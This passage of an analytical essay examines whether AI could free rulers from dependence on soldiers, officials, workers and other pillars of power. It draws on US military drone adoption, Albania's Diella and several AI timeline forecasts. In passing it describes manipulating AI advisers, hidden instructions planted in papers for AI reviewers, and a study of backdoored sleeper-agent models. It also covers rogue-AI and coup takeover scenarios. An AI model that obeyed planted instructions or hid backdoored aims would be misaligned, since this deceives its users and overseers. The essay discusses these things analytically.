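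This version leaves out public services, which matter a great deal in the theory. With $100 million, a ruler can give 100 supporters $1 million each, which is worth more to each of them than any water system. Divided among five million voters, the same money comes to $20 each, and clean water may be worth far more to them. The theory therefore predicts that as the coalition shrinks, people outside it will get worse government. But Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the book's statistical results disappear when the analysis properly accounts for how democratic a country is.

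AI may also change who belongs to the coalition before it makes the coalition smaller. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) suggests that China's AI companies could produce a new elite that owes its success to Xi and would support him against established elites. One of Xi's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology. Kaire adds that nobody knows yet how far this will go. If such an elite emerged, Xi would depend less on the old elites but would have to keep new allies satisfied.

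### Who steers the adviser

Whoever controls an AI adviser's instructions can influence the ruler who relies on it. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested a mild form of this by asking 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and it changed both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. A ruler's chief of staff could do something similar by telling the AI adviser to emphasise one general's failures.

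The investigation into AKSHI led people to ask whether somebody could program Diella to ignore certain evidence of corruption, according to a *New York Times* report that Alfapress republished. The Tirana Times describes AKSHI as "an office under the Prime Minister's authority", so Rama might be able to influence Diella's answers. In October 2025 he promised 83 more assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament. If one agency set them all up, it could slant the advice given to the people who can remove him.

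Outsiders can try to steer an adviser too. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 academic papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. A company bidding for a contract could hide similar text in its documents.

The system might also have aims that its owners don't know about. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary checks while keeping such aims, but not that they arise by accident.

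Rama responds to such worries by saying that anyone will be able to check Diella's work by hand. That is a reasonable safeguard for tenders, because a losing bidder has a reason to go through the documents and complain. It would work less well for a ruler who privately asks an AI which general to dismiss. The general would have good reason to challenge the answer, but the ruler would not want him to see it.

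## Whether institutions will delay replacement, judged by the US military's adoption of drones

Even where AI could do the work of soldiers, clerks or advisers, a government may take years to adopt it. Part of the delay is institutional friction, which comes from rules, budgets, habits and interests rather than technical limits. The US military is a good case for studying this friction because it has the largest budget of any military and the leading AI companies are American. If it automates slowly, a shortage of money or technology can't be the whole reason.

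The US military has been slow to make much simpler changes than adopting drones. In 2013 the Army began developing a replacement for its fitness test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run, and it settled on one in June 2025. Steckler (2026) describes this twelve-year process in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* before asking how long the military will take to adopt autonomous drones.

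### Eight barriers to autonomous drones

Jake Steckler is a researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, and a former Army aviation officer. The study draws on that experience and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities. It groups the barriers under eight headings.

1. Technical problems: the best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.
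2. Military culture: in 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre argued against buying many more drones, because they would take money from crewed aircraft.
3. Bureaucracy: the Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous drones within two years but had delivered only hundreds by August 2025.
4. Politics: the Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, but committees in Congress have repeatedly blocked it.
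5. Industry: the United States restricts Chinese parts in weapons, and one manufacturer said this makes drones 100 times more expensive to build there.
6. Testing: the Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew about a year after the Navy ordered it in 2012, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019.
7. Integration into units: in 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.
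8. Human oversight: pilots who needed permission to fire waited about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

Steckler gives examples but does not measure how many years of delay each barrier adds. The most detailed one is from Steckler's own branch. In 2006 an Army task force in Iraq paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, and a commander said that this raised the mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with an ageing drone called the Shadow, which took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army still kept the programme going until 2025. In 2024, months after announcing that the pairing would end, it published a paper praising it.

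Steckler concludes that the military resists new methods but sticks stubbornly to a change once it has begun. Experience with the Shadow drone also shows that buying a machine is easier than getting people to use it. A ruler could order an army to accept robots and find years later that most of them had stayed in storage.

### What a total war would change

Steckler thinks a total war with a rival such as China would lower most of these barriers. Political obstacles would probably fall first, and the bureaucracy would speed up as they did. Within weeks of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US government set up a board with sweeping power over industry. Commanders might still prefer familiar weapons at first, but Ukraine's leaders dropped their doubts about small first-person-view drones once troops at the front needed them.

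Other barriers would last longer. Even with more money, the United States could not quickly replace the batteries, rare-earth minerals and simpler chips it now gets from China. Units would still need time to train and to reorganise their supplies, and commanders would want to approve the use of force. Rushed equipment can also be unreliable. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into service in the Second World War, and engine problems destroyed more of the aircraft than enemy fire did.

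Smaller wars have had much less effect. American troops in Iraq urgently asked for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, but deliveries took years, and Steckler writes that hundreds of people died because of the delays.

Total war lowers the barriers to adoption largely by making legislators, generals and engineers want the same thing. A domestic crackdown or a coup would divide them, so a ruler who wanted machines for either purpose could not count on the same cooperation.

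### An army whose equipment is mostly crewed and offline

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) discusses the fear that a rogue AI might seize power by force. Steckler points out that the US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and that people operate most of its equipment, which generally has no internet connection. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. Steckler writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

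Unlike a rogue AI, a president doesn't need to hack a helicopter, because the president can order its crew to take off. But the crew can refuse, and an AI loyal to the president could not fly the helicopter in their place. To stop depending on crews, the government would have to replace or rebuild thousands of aircraft, ships and tanks, which takes far longer than installing software.

Steckler gives several examples of how long the US military keeps old equipment in use. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still flying it almost 40 years later.

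These cases show that armies are slow to discard old equipment, but not necessarily that they are slow to acquire new equipment. The Army formed its first armoured divisions while some soldiers were still on horseback. Old equipment protects against a ruler only if its crews would fight or if the ruler needs their help, so it does little against a coup in which most units stay in barracks.

### Desk work at the Pentagon

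AI should spread faster among staff officers, who have no armour or engines to replace, but Canter (2026) reports in *Automating the Action Officer* that it has changed their work little so far. Action officers, who do the Pentagon's daily staff work, have much the same duties as their predecessors in 1956: they make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate with other offices.

Samuel Canter, who has done this work at the Pentagon and the White House, divides a typical job into five stages. A request arrives, somebody assigns it, an officer analyses the problem, the officer produces a paper or briefing, and somebody follows it up. If a general asked whether the Army had enough drone batteries, an AI agent could send the request to the right office, search the inventories and draft the answer within minutes. It would have more trouble getting a faster response from a logistics office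 that disliked the answer and took three weeks to comment on it.

Canter is confident that agencies can automate much of this work. Software for it already exists, but agencies lack guidance on where to use it. Canter warns, however, that too much automation would weaken officers' critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability.

Some staff may have personal reasons to adopt AI slowly. CNAS, a Washington think tank, cites a RAND finding that people's concern about losing their value to the organisation was one obstacle to AI (CNAS 2020).

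### The argument that AI will spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform economies and societies. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Adoption is followed by diffusion, in which organisations change their processes and structures, and societies change their laws and norms, as *Lab vs. Life* explains. Similarly, factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had rearranged their machines, which took decades.

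On this view, AI could improve very quickly in the laboratory while ministries hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether an offender will commit another crime. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They also cite a study that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

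The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, quotes both findings in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* but disputes what they mean. It argues that the most aggressive adopters determine the pace, so the caution of hospitals and courts matters little. It also argues that workplaces don't need to be redesigned for a general AI system, because people can consult it as a lawyer consults a paralegal. In one survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In another, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

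Evidence from late 2026 supports something in between. Economists told Kevin Warsh, head of the US central bank, that companies' use of AI is "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). They also said that white-collar workers might face something like the "China shock", when Chinese imports eliminated many American factory jobs. So although companies' use of AI is shallow today, any later job losses could still be sudden.

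Counting hours, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, is the better way to measure replacement, because AI has to take over most of an official's hours to replace the official. A ministry where everyone consults a chatbot for ten minutes a day still needs its staff. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure, since a White House aide could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. That is a good objection to using hours to measure influence.

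Narayanan (2026) also limited the claim in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that their framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for instance if AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project expects such a discontinuity within two to ten years, and thinks a superintelligent AI could help cut red tape. It accepts that industry has more barriers, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories.

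AI may be particularly hard to use in war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI has succeeded in favourable institutional conditions that war may not provide. Conditions in a stable country's tax office or police database are closer to those of commerce than to those of war, so the military's experience with drones may overstate how long a government would take to automate its paperwork.

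### How fast armies have moved in 2025 and 2026

War speeds up adoption. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, but by the time of Steckler's study it could do so in two weeks. Failures do little enough harm that the military can accept them. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler. In the year to November 2026, the number of missions by Ukraine's ground robots grew about elevenfold.

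Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects this pressure to push people out of military decisions. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described a "battlefield singularity", a point when war becomes too fast and complex for people to keep up with. Armies might not want this, but each would fear being slower than its enemy.

Ukraine still relies on human drone pilots. It trained more than 50,000 in 2025 because people still flew better than the available software. Rivals push an army to adopt whatever works soonest, and so far that has usually been a machine with a person steering it.

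Even within the Pentagon, drone adoption has been uneven. Replicator, a flagship programme, missed its target partly because a committee of the armed services chose the drones and the team had to use existing contracts. A small company with a proven design got through the Pentagon much faster. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks, which had perhaps fifteen employees, received a $30 million contract for an attack drone called LUCAS, which the company's engineers had copied from an Iranian design. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

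Software can spread faster still once an army has somewhere to put it. The Pentagon began developing Maven, a system that finds targets in images and other data, in 2017. According to an American intelligence official, it raised the number of targets that staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised that to 5,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about

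13,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 340

a day. Unless these figures count very different things, staff could process far more targets than the military hit. Aircraft, bombs, crews and commanders' decisions probably set the limit. Agents that work with existing software can therefore speed up an office without doing much for the units that carry out its plans.

A determined leader can also remove procedures. In 2025 the Trump administration abolished the Pentagon's formal process for deciding which capabilities the military needs. In May it ordered a staff cut of nearly 74% at the office that oversees weapons testing. Governments may build new safeguards more slowly than they remove old ones. By February 2026 the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

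Removing a procedure doesn't guarantee faster adoption, however. Steckler warns that without agreed requirements, companies may not know what to build, and that soldiers won't trust equipment nobody has tested properly.

A ruler could avoid much of this delay by building a new unit beside the old ones. The Army's 25th Infantry Division has a group of thirteen people who build and test their own drones. A new unit can choose its recruits and has no pilots whose careers depend on helicopters. This seems the best reply to Steckler's point about two million troops, because a ruler with a separate guard, as in the Gulf, may not have to convert the rest of the army. Building a new unit works less well for civilian offices. A second tax administration would need the first one's records and legal powers, and taxpayers would have to know which of the two to pay.

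### Which delays a ruler can end by giving an order

Some of Steckler's barriers are physical. A small battery holds only so much energy, and a factory takes time to build. Rulers cannot ease these limits by decree, but better technology and investment can help.

Other delays come from people's reluctance. An official who insists on another test or a captain who puts off an update is withholding cooperation. Within each barrier, the table roughly separates the two kinds of delay, a distinction Steckler does not make.

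| Barrier | Delay that would remain if everyone agreed | Delay that depends on people's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Weak chips and batteries on small drones | Very little |
| Culture | Very little | Commanders' preference for crewed aircraft |
| Bureaucracy | Time to plan and place orders | Committees, approvals and contract rules |
| Politics | None | Votes in Congress, protests, resignations |
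| Industry | Missing parts and factories | Limits on Chinese parts |
| Testing | Time to run enough trials | How many failures officials will accept |
| Integration | Time to train crews and organise supplies | Units' willingness to use the machines |
| Oversight | Very little, if the machine can decide | Commanders' and lawyers' insistence on approval |

The units that left their Shadows behind had better aircraft available, and the warship captain was presumably worried about the ship. Most of this reluctance is unrelated to resisting a ruler, but it can delay a ruler as effectively as Chinese officials' deliberate opposition delayed Zero Trust.

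Suppose a ruler wants a force of police drones, and police chiefs, lawyers and budget officials have to agree before work can begin. If winning them over takes nine years, and building the drones and training the crews takes another three, the force will be ready in twelve years. A ruler who dismisses the objectors and settles the matter in one year can have it in four. Dismissing people doesn't shorten the three years of building and training, but the ruler could shorten them by buying finished drones and hiring trained crews from abroad.

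A forecast that AI will take decades to spread through government may therefore assume that nobody in charge will override the people who object. That assumption is reasonable for most ministries in most years, but much weaker for a ruler who expects to lose power. Such a ruler may care more about whether the machines obey than about wasted money or dead soldiers.

Overriding people still causes problems. In the Vietnam War, the US government rushed the M-16 rifle into service, and marines had to rely on it even though it often jammed. In 2025 the Pentagon cut about 8% of its civilian staff and lost much of what they knew. Engineers can also quit or refuse to do the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, and Google did not renew the contract, though in 2025 it dropped its ban on using AI in weapons. A ruler who pushes through a new armed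 force may also alarm the officers it threatens, as Ghana's president did before the coup of 1966.

Some of these drawbacks would matter less at home than at the front. An army that buys unreliable drones may lose a battle, but if a police force's drones fail to release gas one time in ten, it can send another. Testing also protects the people on the ground, so a ruler who doesn't mind injuring them can skip much of it.

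The people whose reluctance slows automation are often the ones it would replace, so they can delay it only while they still have their jobs. The warship captain could put off an update, but on a ship without a crew, engineers ashore would make that decision, and a ruler would have fewer people to persuade or dismiss.

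## The order in which the pillars could be replaced

Rulers will probably stop needing some groups years before others. AI already does much of China's online censorship, whereas police robots still can't arrest anyone by themselves. But rulers may not want to automate the easiest jobs first. The order affects how well the groups rulers still need can protect everyone else.

### How the ten cases compare

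The table compares the ten cases as of December 2026. Its entries are rough judgements because hardly any government publishes how much of each job its machines do.

| Case | What AI does now | Who remains | Cost of errors to the ruler | Physical work left | When refusal would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censors and newsreaders, China and Russia | Much of the screening, some newsreading | Officials, editors, filter engineers | Low | Almost none | After weeks, if at all |
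| Civil servants, UAE | Helps staff, decides little | Most officials | Medium | Inspections | Days for payments, months for audits |
| Secret police and riot police, East Germany, China and Iran | Much of the listening and searching, no arrests | Officers, guards, informers | Low if the victims have no power | Arrests, guarding, crowd control | Hours during a protest |
| Soldiers, Ukraine | Helps find targets and follow routes | Operators, mechanics, infantry | High | Searching and holding ground | Hours in battle |
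| Palace guards, the Gulf | Nothing known | Local and foreign guards | Very high | Nearly all of it | Minutes to hours in a coup |
| Strikers, Germany and Myanmar | Little, though older software runs many routine processes | Dispatchers, drivers, nurses, repair crews | Low to very high | Most of it | Hours for power, months for schools |
| Taxpayers, Kuwait and the United States | A small but growing share of office work | Most workers | Medium | Work that earns over half of wages | Weeks to months |
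| Engineers and suppliers, Russia and the Gulf | Up to half of short research tasks at OpenAI | Senior engineers, repair crews, chip makers | High | Cooling, power, chip production | At once for a foreign model, years for chips |
| Ministers and allies, Albania | Information and drafts | Anyone with followers | High and hard to notice | Almost none | Days, if allies leave together |
| Military crews and staff, United States | Finds targets, helps with paperwork | Over two million troops | High | Operating and repairing equipment | Hours in war |

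AI does the most in jobs where people work on a screen and mistakes do little harm, such as censorship. A ruler could be overthrown or killed if a robot guard opened the wrong gate. Ministers and allies are an exception because, although their work is mostly talk, a ruler can't replace them with AI as long as other people obey them.

### The likeliest order

If rulers automated each kind of work as soon as machines could do it, they might stop needing people in this order:

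1. Content reviewers and newsreaders.
2. Desk officials, and the analysts who read and listen for the secret police.
3. Software engineers.
4. Taxpayers with office jobs.
5. Soldiers who fight or hold buildings.
6. Police and guards who arrest people, break up crowds and run prisons.
7. Workers who produce things outside factories or repair the equipment that machines depend on.

Allies would lose importance when their followers did. For example, a general would matter less after the fifth step, but a miners' leader might matter until the seventh.

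The most certain part of this order is that office work could be replaced before physical work. A post on the forum LessWrong, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, cites a November 2025 estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that existing technology could in principle automate 57% of American working hours. The post presents the automation of manual work as much less certain, because experts such as the roboticist Ken Goldberg doubt that humanoid robots will be ready in three to five years. Even military drones need some manual work. Steckler notes that someone has to switch on a small drone before it flies, and that crews load larger attack drones onto catapults.

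Engineers could lose their importance before officials do. AI companies can give their engineers a new agent the day it is ready, while a ministry may first have to change its rules. Gunitsky expects AI systems to need engineers for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced the systems would soon be fully autonomous.

The order of the last three steps is a guess. A robot that could find and mend a leaking pipe could probably also guard a cell, so a single good design might make all three possible within a few years. Forethought suggests that if AI can automate software and hardware research, it may speed up its own progress so much that many powerful abilities appear at about the same time. If so, the order would depend on what rulers chose to buy.

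Price may not hold them back for long. Forethought quotes a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. At $18, keeping one robot on duty all year would cost

18 × 24 × 365 ≈ $158,000

Erik Prince's foreign soldiers cost Abu Dhabi about $132,000 each, and filling one post around the clock takes at least three people. A robot guard would therefore already be cheaper, if it could do the job.

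### Why rulers might choose a different order

A ruler may care more about removing a threat than about saving money. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed more than two thirds of them and popular uprisings about a tenth. Most dictators therefore have more reason to replace their guards, who could join a coup, than their newsreaders, who help prevent uprisings.

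Suppose a dictator has a 4% chance each year of losing power in a coup and a 0.5% chance of losing it because of something the media publish. If AI could remove 90% of the danger from the media, automating them would lower the yearly risk by 0.45 percentage points. Robot guards would lower it by the same amount if they removed just over 11% of the danger of a coup. The dictator might therefore buy the guards first, even if robots were far worse at guarding than AI is at presenting the news. But officers who hear about the robots might stage a coup before the robots arrive.

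Other rulers have different fears. One who has just survived a general strike might first replace the workers who run power stations and railways, and one who came to power through street protests might first replace the riot police.

Democracies have most of the money and many of the best AI companies, but their laws often require a person to be responsible for an arrest or a refused benefit. Democracies object less to automating weapons for use against a foreign enemy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders will "inevitably" conclude that AI should replace human operators, because it is faster and may be cheaper. That claim is too strong, given how heavily Ukraine still relies on human drone pilots. But a democracy could automate its armed forces early even if none of its leaders wanted to use the machines at home.

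Forethought describes a scenario in which a government, during a crisis with a rival, rushes to buy robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. A later leader could use the robots for a coup, even if nobody who bought or trained them was planning one.

Autocrats can ignore many legal limits, but they often have to rent their AI from abroad. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Autocrats control people partly through fear and reward, and machines respond to neither. AI would also leave these states with many unemployed, angry citizens.

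The first point matters only if training fails, since a ruler doesn't need to threaten a machine that reliably obeys. The second depends on the order of replacement. If a ruler automates offices before police forces, millions of people may lose their jobs while the ruler still needs human officers to control them, some of whom will have unemployed relatives. So the technically easiest order could be dangerous for a ruler who has automated the offices but not yet the police. A ruler who foresaw this would have another reason to automate the police early, or to keep paying officials who had little left to do.

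### Why the order matters

Suppose a ruler orders the arrest of every opposition politician, and officials, workers and soldiers (including police) could each stop the arrests by refusing to cooperate. As long as any one of these groups is still human and willing to refuse, it protects everyone, including people in the other two groups who have been replaced by machines.

To see what the order changes, suppose that officials would refuse with a probability of 30%, workers with 20% and soldiers with 40%, each independently of the others. The chance that at least one group stops the arrests is

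1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 66%

If machines replace the officials first and the workers second, this chance falls to 52% and then to 40%. The soldiers are then the only protection left, but still a substantial one.

If machines replace the soldiers first, the officials and workers can still refuse, and at their old probabilities they would stop the arrests 44% of the time. But the ruler no longer has to persuade them. Robots that always obey can arrest strikers or stand behind a clerk until she signs. If this makes officials and workers only a quarter as likely to refuse, their probabilities fall to 7.5% and 5%, and the chance of stopping the arrests falls to

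1 − 0.925 × 0.95 ≈ 12%

| Groups replaced | Chance of stopping the arrests if soldiers go last | Chance if soldiers go first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 66% |
| One | 52% | 12% |
| Two | 40% | 5% |
| All three | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, machines replace the officials second. Both sequences lead to the same outcome, but people keep much more influence along the way if soldiers are replaced last. That gives them time to notice what is happening and demand safeguards while they can still refuse.

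But human soldiers may not protect anyone else. A ruler who needs only soldiers can give them the money saved on everyone else. Myanmar's troops stayed mostly loyal through months of strikes. The last human pillar is a good safeguard only if its members still care about other people. Conscripts who go home to their families are more likely to care than well-paid guards who live apart.

Soldiers may also never receive an order they recognise as illegal. Forethought argues that AI loyal to a leader could first spread through the government and help with surveillance, censorship and attacks on opponents. An elected leader could dismantle the other checks this way while the army declined to intervene, believing it was respecting the constitution.

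Refusals aren't independent either. During the Kapp Putsch, each group's refusal encouraged the others. Kulveit and colleagues make the related argument that losing influence over the economy makes it harder to keep influence over the state, and vice versa. Replacing officials and workers would therefore probably make soldiers less likely to refuse, so 40% may be too high for the last stage.

Automating the soldiers first is less useful to a ruler than the table suggests, because coercion has limits too. A robot can force an engineer to sit at a desk, but not to notice a fault. Still, the Soviet Union got good work from imprisoned engineers, including Andrei Tupolev, who designed a bomber while under arrest. Coercion may work worst on people in foreign countries. If a ruler replaces soldiers with rented machines, the company that supplies the machines may gain the power to refuse that the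 soldiers had, as Cotra fears.

Citizens can win safeguards more easily while rulers still depend on them. *Position* (2026) therefore recommends that governments tax the use of AI before unemployment removes their reason to care about citizens' needs. The paper's comparison with oil states is careless, since it wrongly says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The tax could also contribute to the problem it is meant to prevent, because it would give governments an income that doesn't depend on wages. It would protect citizens better if the law required the money to be paid directly to them and a ruler could not easily change that law.

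### How soon it could happen

The most specific recent forecast is mainly about office work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially.

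Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, the organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This means that AI alone multiplies the pace by about

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

But METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The same calculation then gives 1.2 to 2.4, so AI may be adding much less than the headline figure, or much more. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

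The same group has changed its forecast several times within a year. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that AI would fully automate coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had predicted. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter. Three months later, the group moved its dates much earlier. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but dates that move this much could easily move again.

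If the November forecast is right, AI could do the work in the first four steps by about 2028. Ministries would still have to adopt it, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades, although a determined ruler could adopt it faster. The forecast includes little that bears directly on when robots could replace police or plumbers.

A different forecast concerns how concentrated power might eventually become. Writing for Forethought's newsletter in November, nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of both should therefore count only

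0.5 × 0.23 ≈ 12%

for this outcome, plus whatever chance they see of reaching it in other ways. The figure also comes from gut estimates and a simple model that uses more gut estimates, so it is mainly useful for comparing routes.

More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader working with a leading AI company. Routes in which company leaders act without a head of government add up to only about 8%, mainly because their own government could see the danger and stop them. In this forecast, human police and soldiers are still a serious obstacle for a company, but a smaller one for a leader they already obey.

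A ruler could also stop needing the people of one country without controlling the future of humanity. Under the same assumptions, the chance of that happening in at least one country should be higher than 23%, but nobody seems to have published an estimate.

Sceptics mostly avoid giving numbers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) calls the assumption of unhindered technological progress "highly unlikely in the real world", because society shapes what gets built and used. This is a fair criticism of scenarios with a fixed date. It is a weaker objection to the argument that people lose influence as governments need them less, since that could happen even if progress were interrupted many times.

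*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a group of thinkers who expect AI to replace people in many tasks but not to let one country or company prevail over all others. If they are right, nonplus's outcome is very unlikely. But rulers could stop depending on their own citizens without defeating every foreign army.

Steckler argues that a rogue AI would have to overcome so many obstacles that a takeover is improbable, and gives no figure. The argument also applies, more weakly, to a ruler who wants an army of machines. If there are four obstacles and each has a 30% chance of disappearing independently, the chance that all four disappear is

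0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%

But the obstacles probably aren't independent, because one event might remove several of them. Steckler concluded in a study of military drones that a total war would lower most of the barriers. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a major war, which would give each obstacle an 80% chance of disappearing. Even if the overall chance for each obstacle stayed at 30%, the chance that all four disappear would be about 8%, ten times what it would be if they were independent.

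### Signs that a ruler no longer needs a group

People can check some of these predictions without knowing what the best AI models can do. The table lists signs to look for and other possible explanations for them.

| Pillar | Sign | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces and police | Robots clear a hostile crowd without operators | People are steering them from out of sight |
| Armed forces and police | A palace guard buys machines and cuts its total staff, including mechanics | Contractors now do the maintenance |
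| Civil administration | AI agents authorise payments, and the payments continue through a walkout | Managers are filling in |
| Production and taxes | The share of revenue from wages falls for several years | A tax cut or a boom in oil prices |
| Production and taxes | A long general strike barely reduces output | Companies had large stocks |
| Media | Platforms stop hiring reviewers | Staffing firms hire them instead |
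| Technical maintenance | A government stops paying extra to keep its engineers | It is short of money, as Russia may be |
| Elite advisers | A ruler dismisses a popular general and the troops do nothing | They obey whoever holds the post |

Strikes provide some of the best evidence, because they show what a service can do without its staff. When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government still needed thousands of substitutes. A similar strike in which nobody had to fill in would be strong evidence that the government no longer depended on the strikers.

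Training and recruitment may change first. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to invest less in human skills as soon as they think AI will take over the work. If a tax office stops training auditors, that shows what its managers expect, and they may be wrong. But it also makes returning to human auditors harder, because after ten years there may be few experienced ones left to hire.

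Other changes may leave no outward sign. Journalists can count robots at a parade, but they can't see whose orders the robots would follow if the president and the courts disagreed. A software update could change that overnight without altering the number of soldiers, the budget or the look of the machines. To find out, outsiders would need access to the software and its training, and a ruler with something to hide would refuse them that access.
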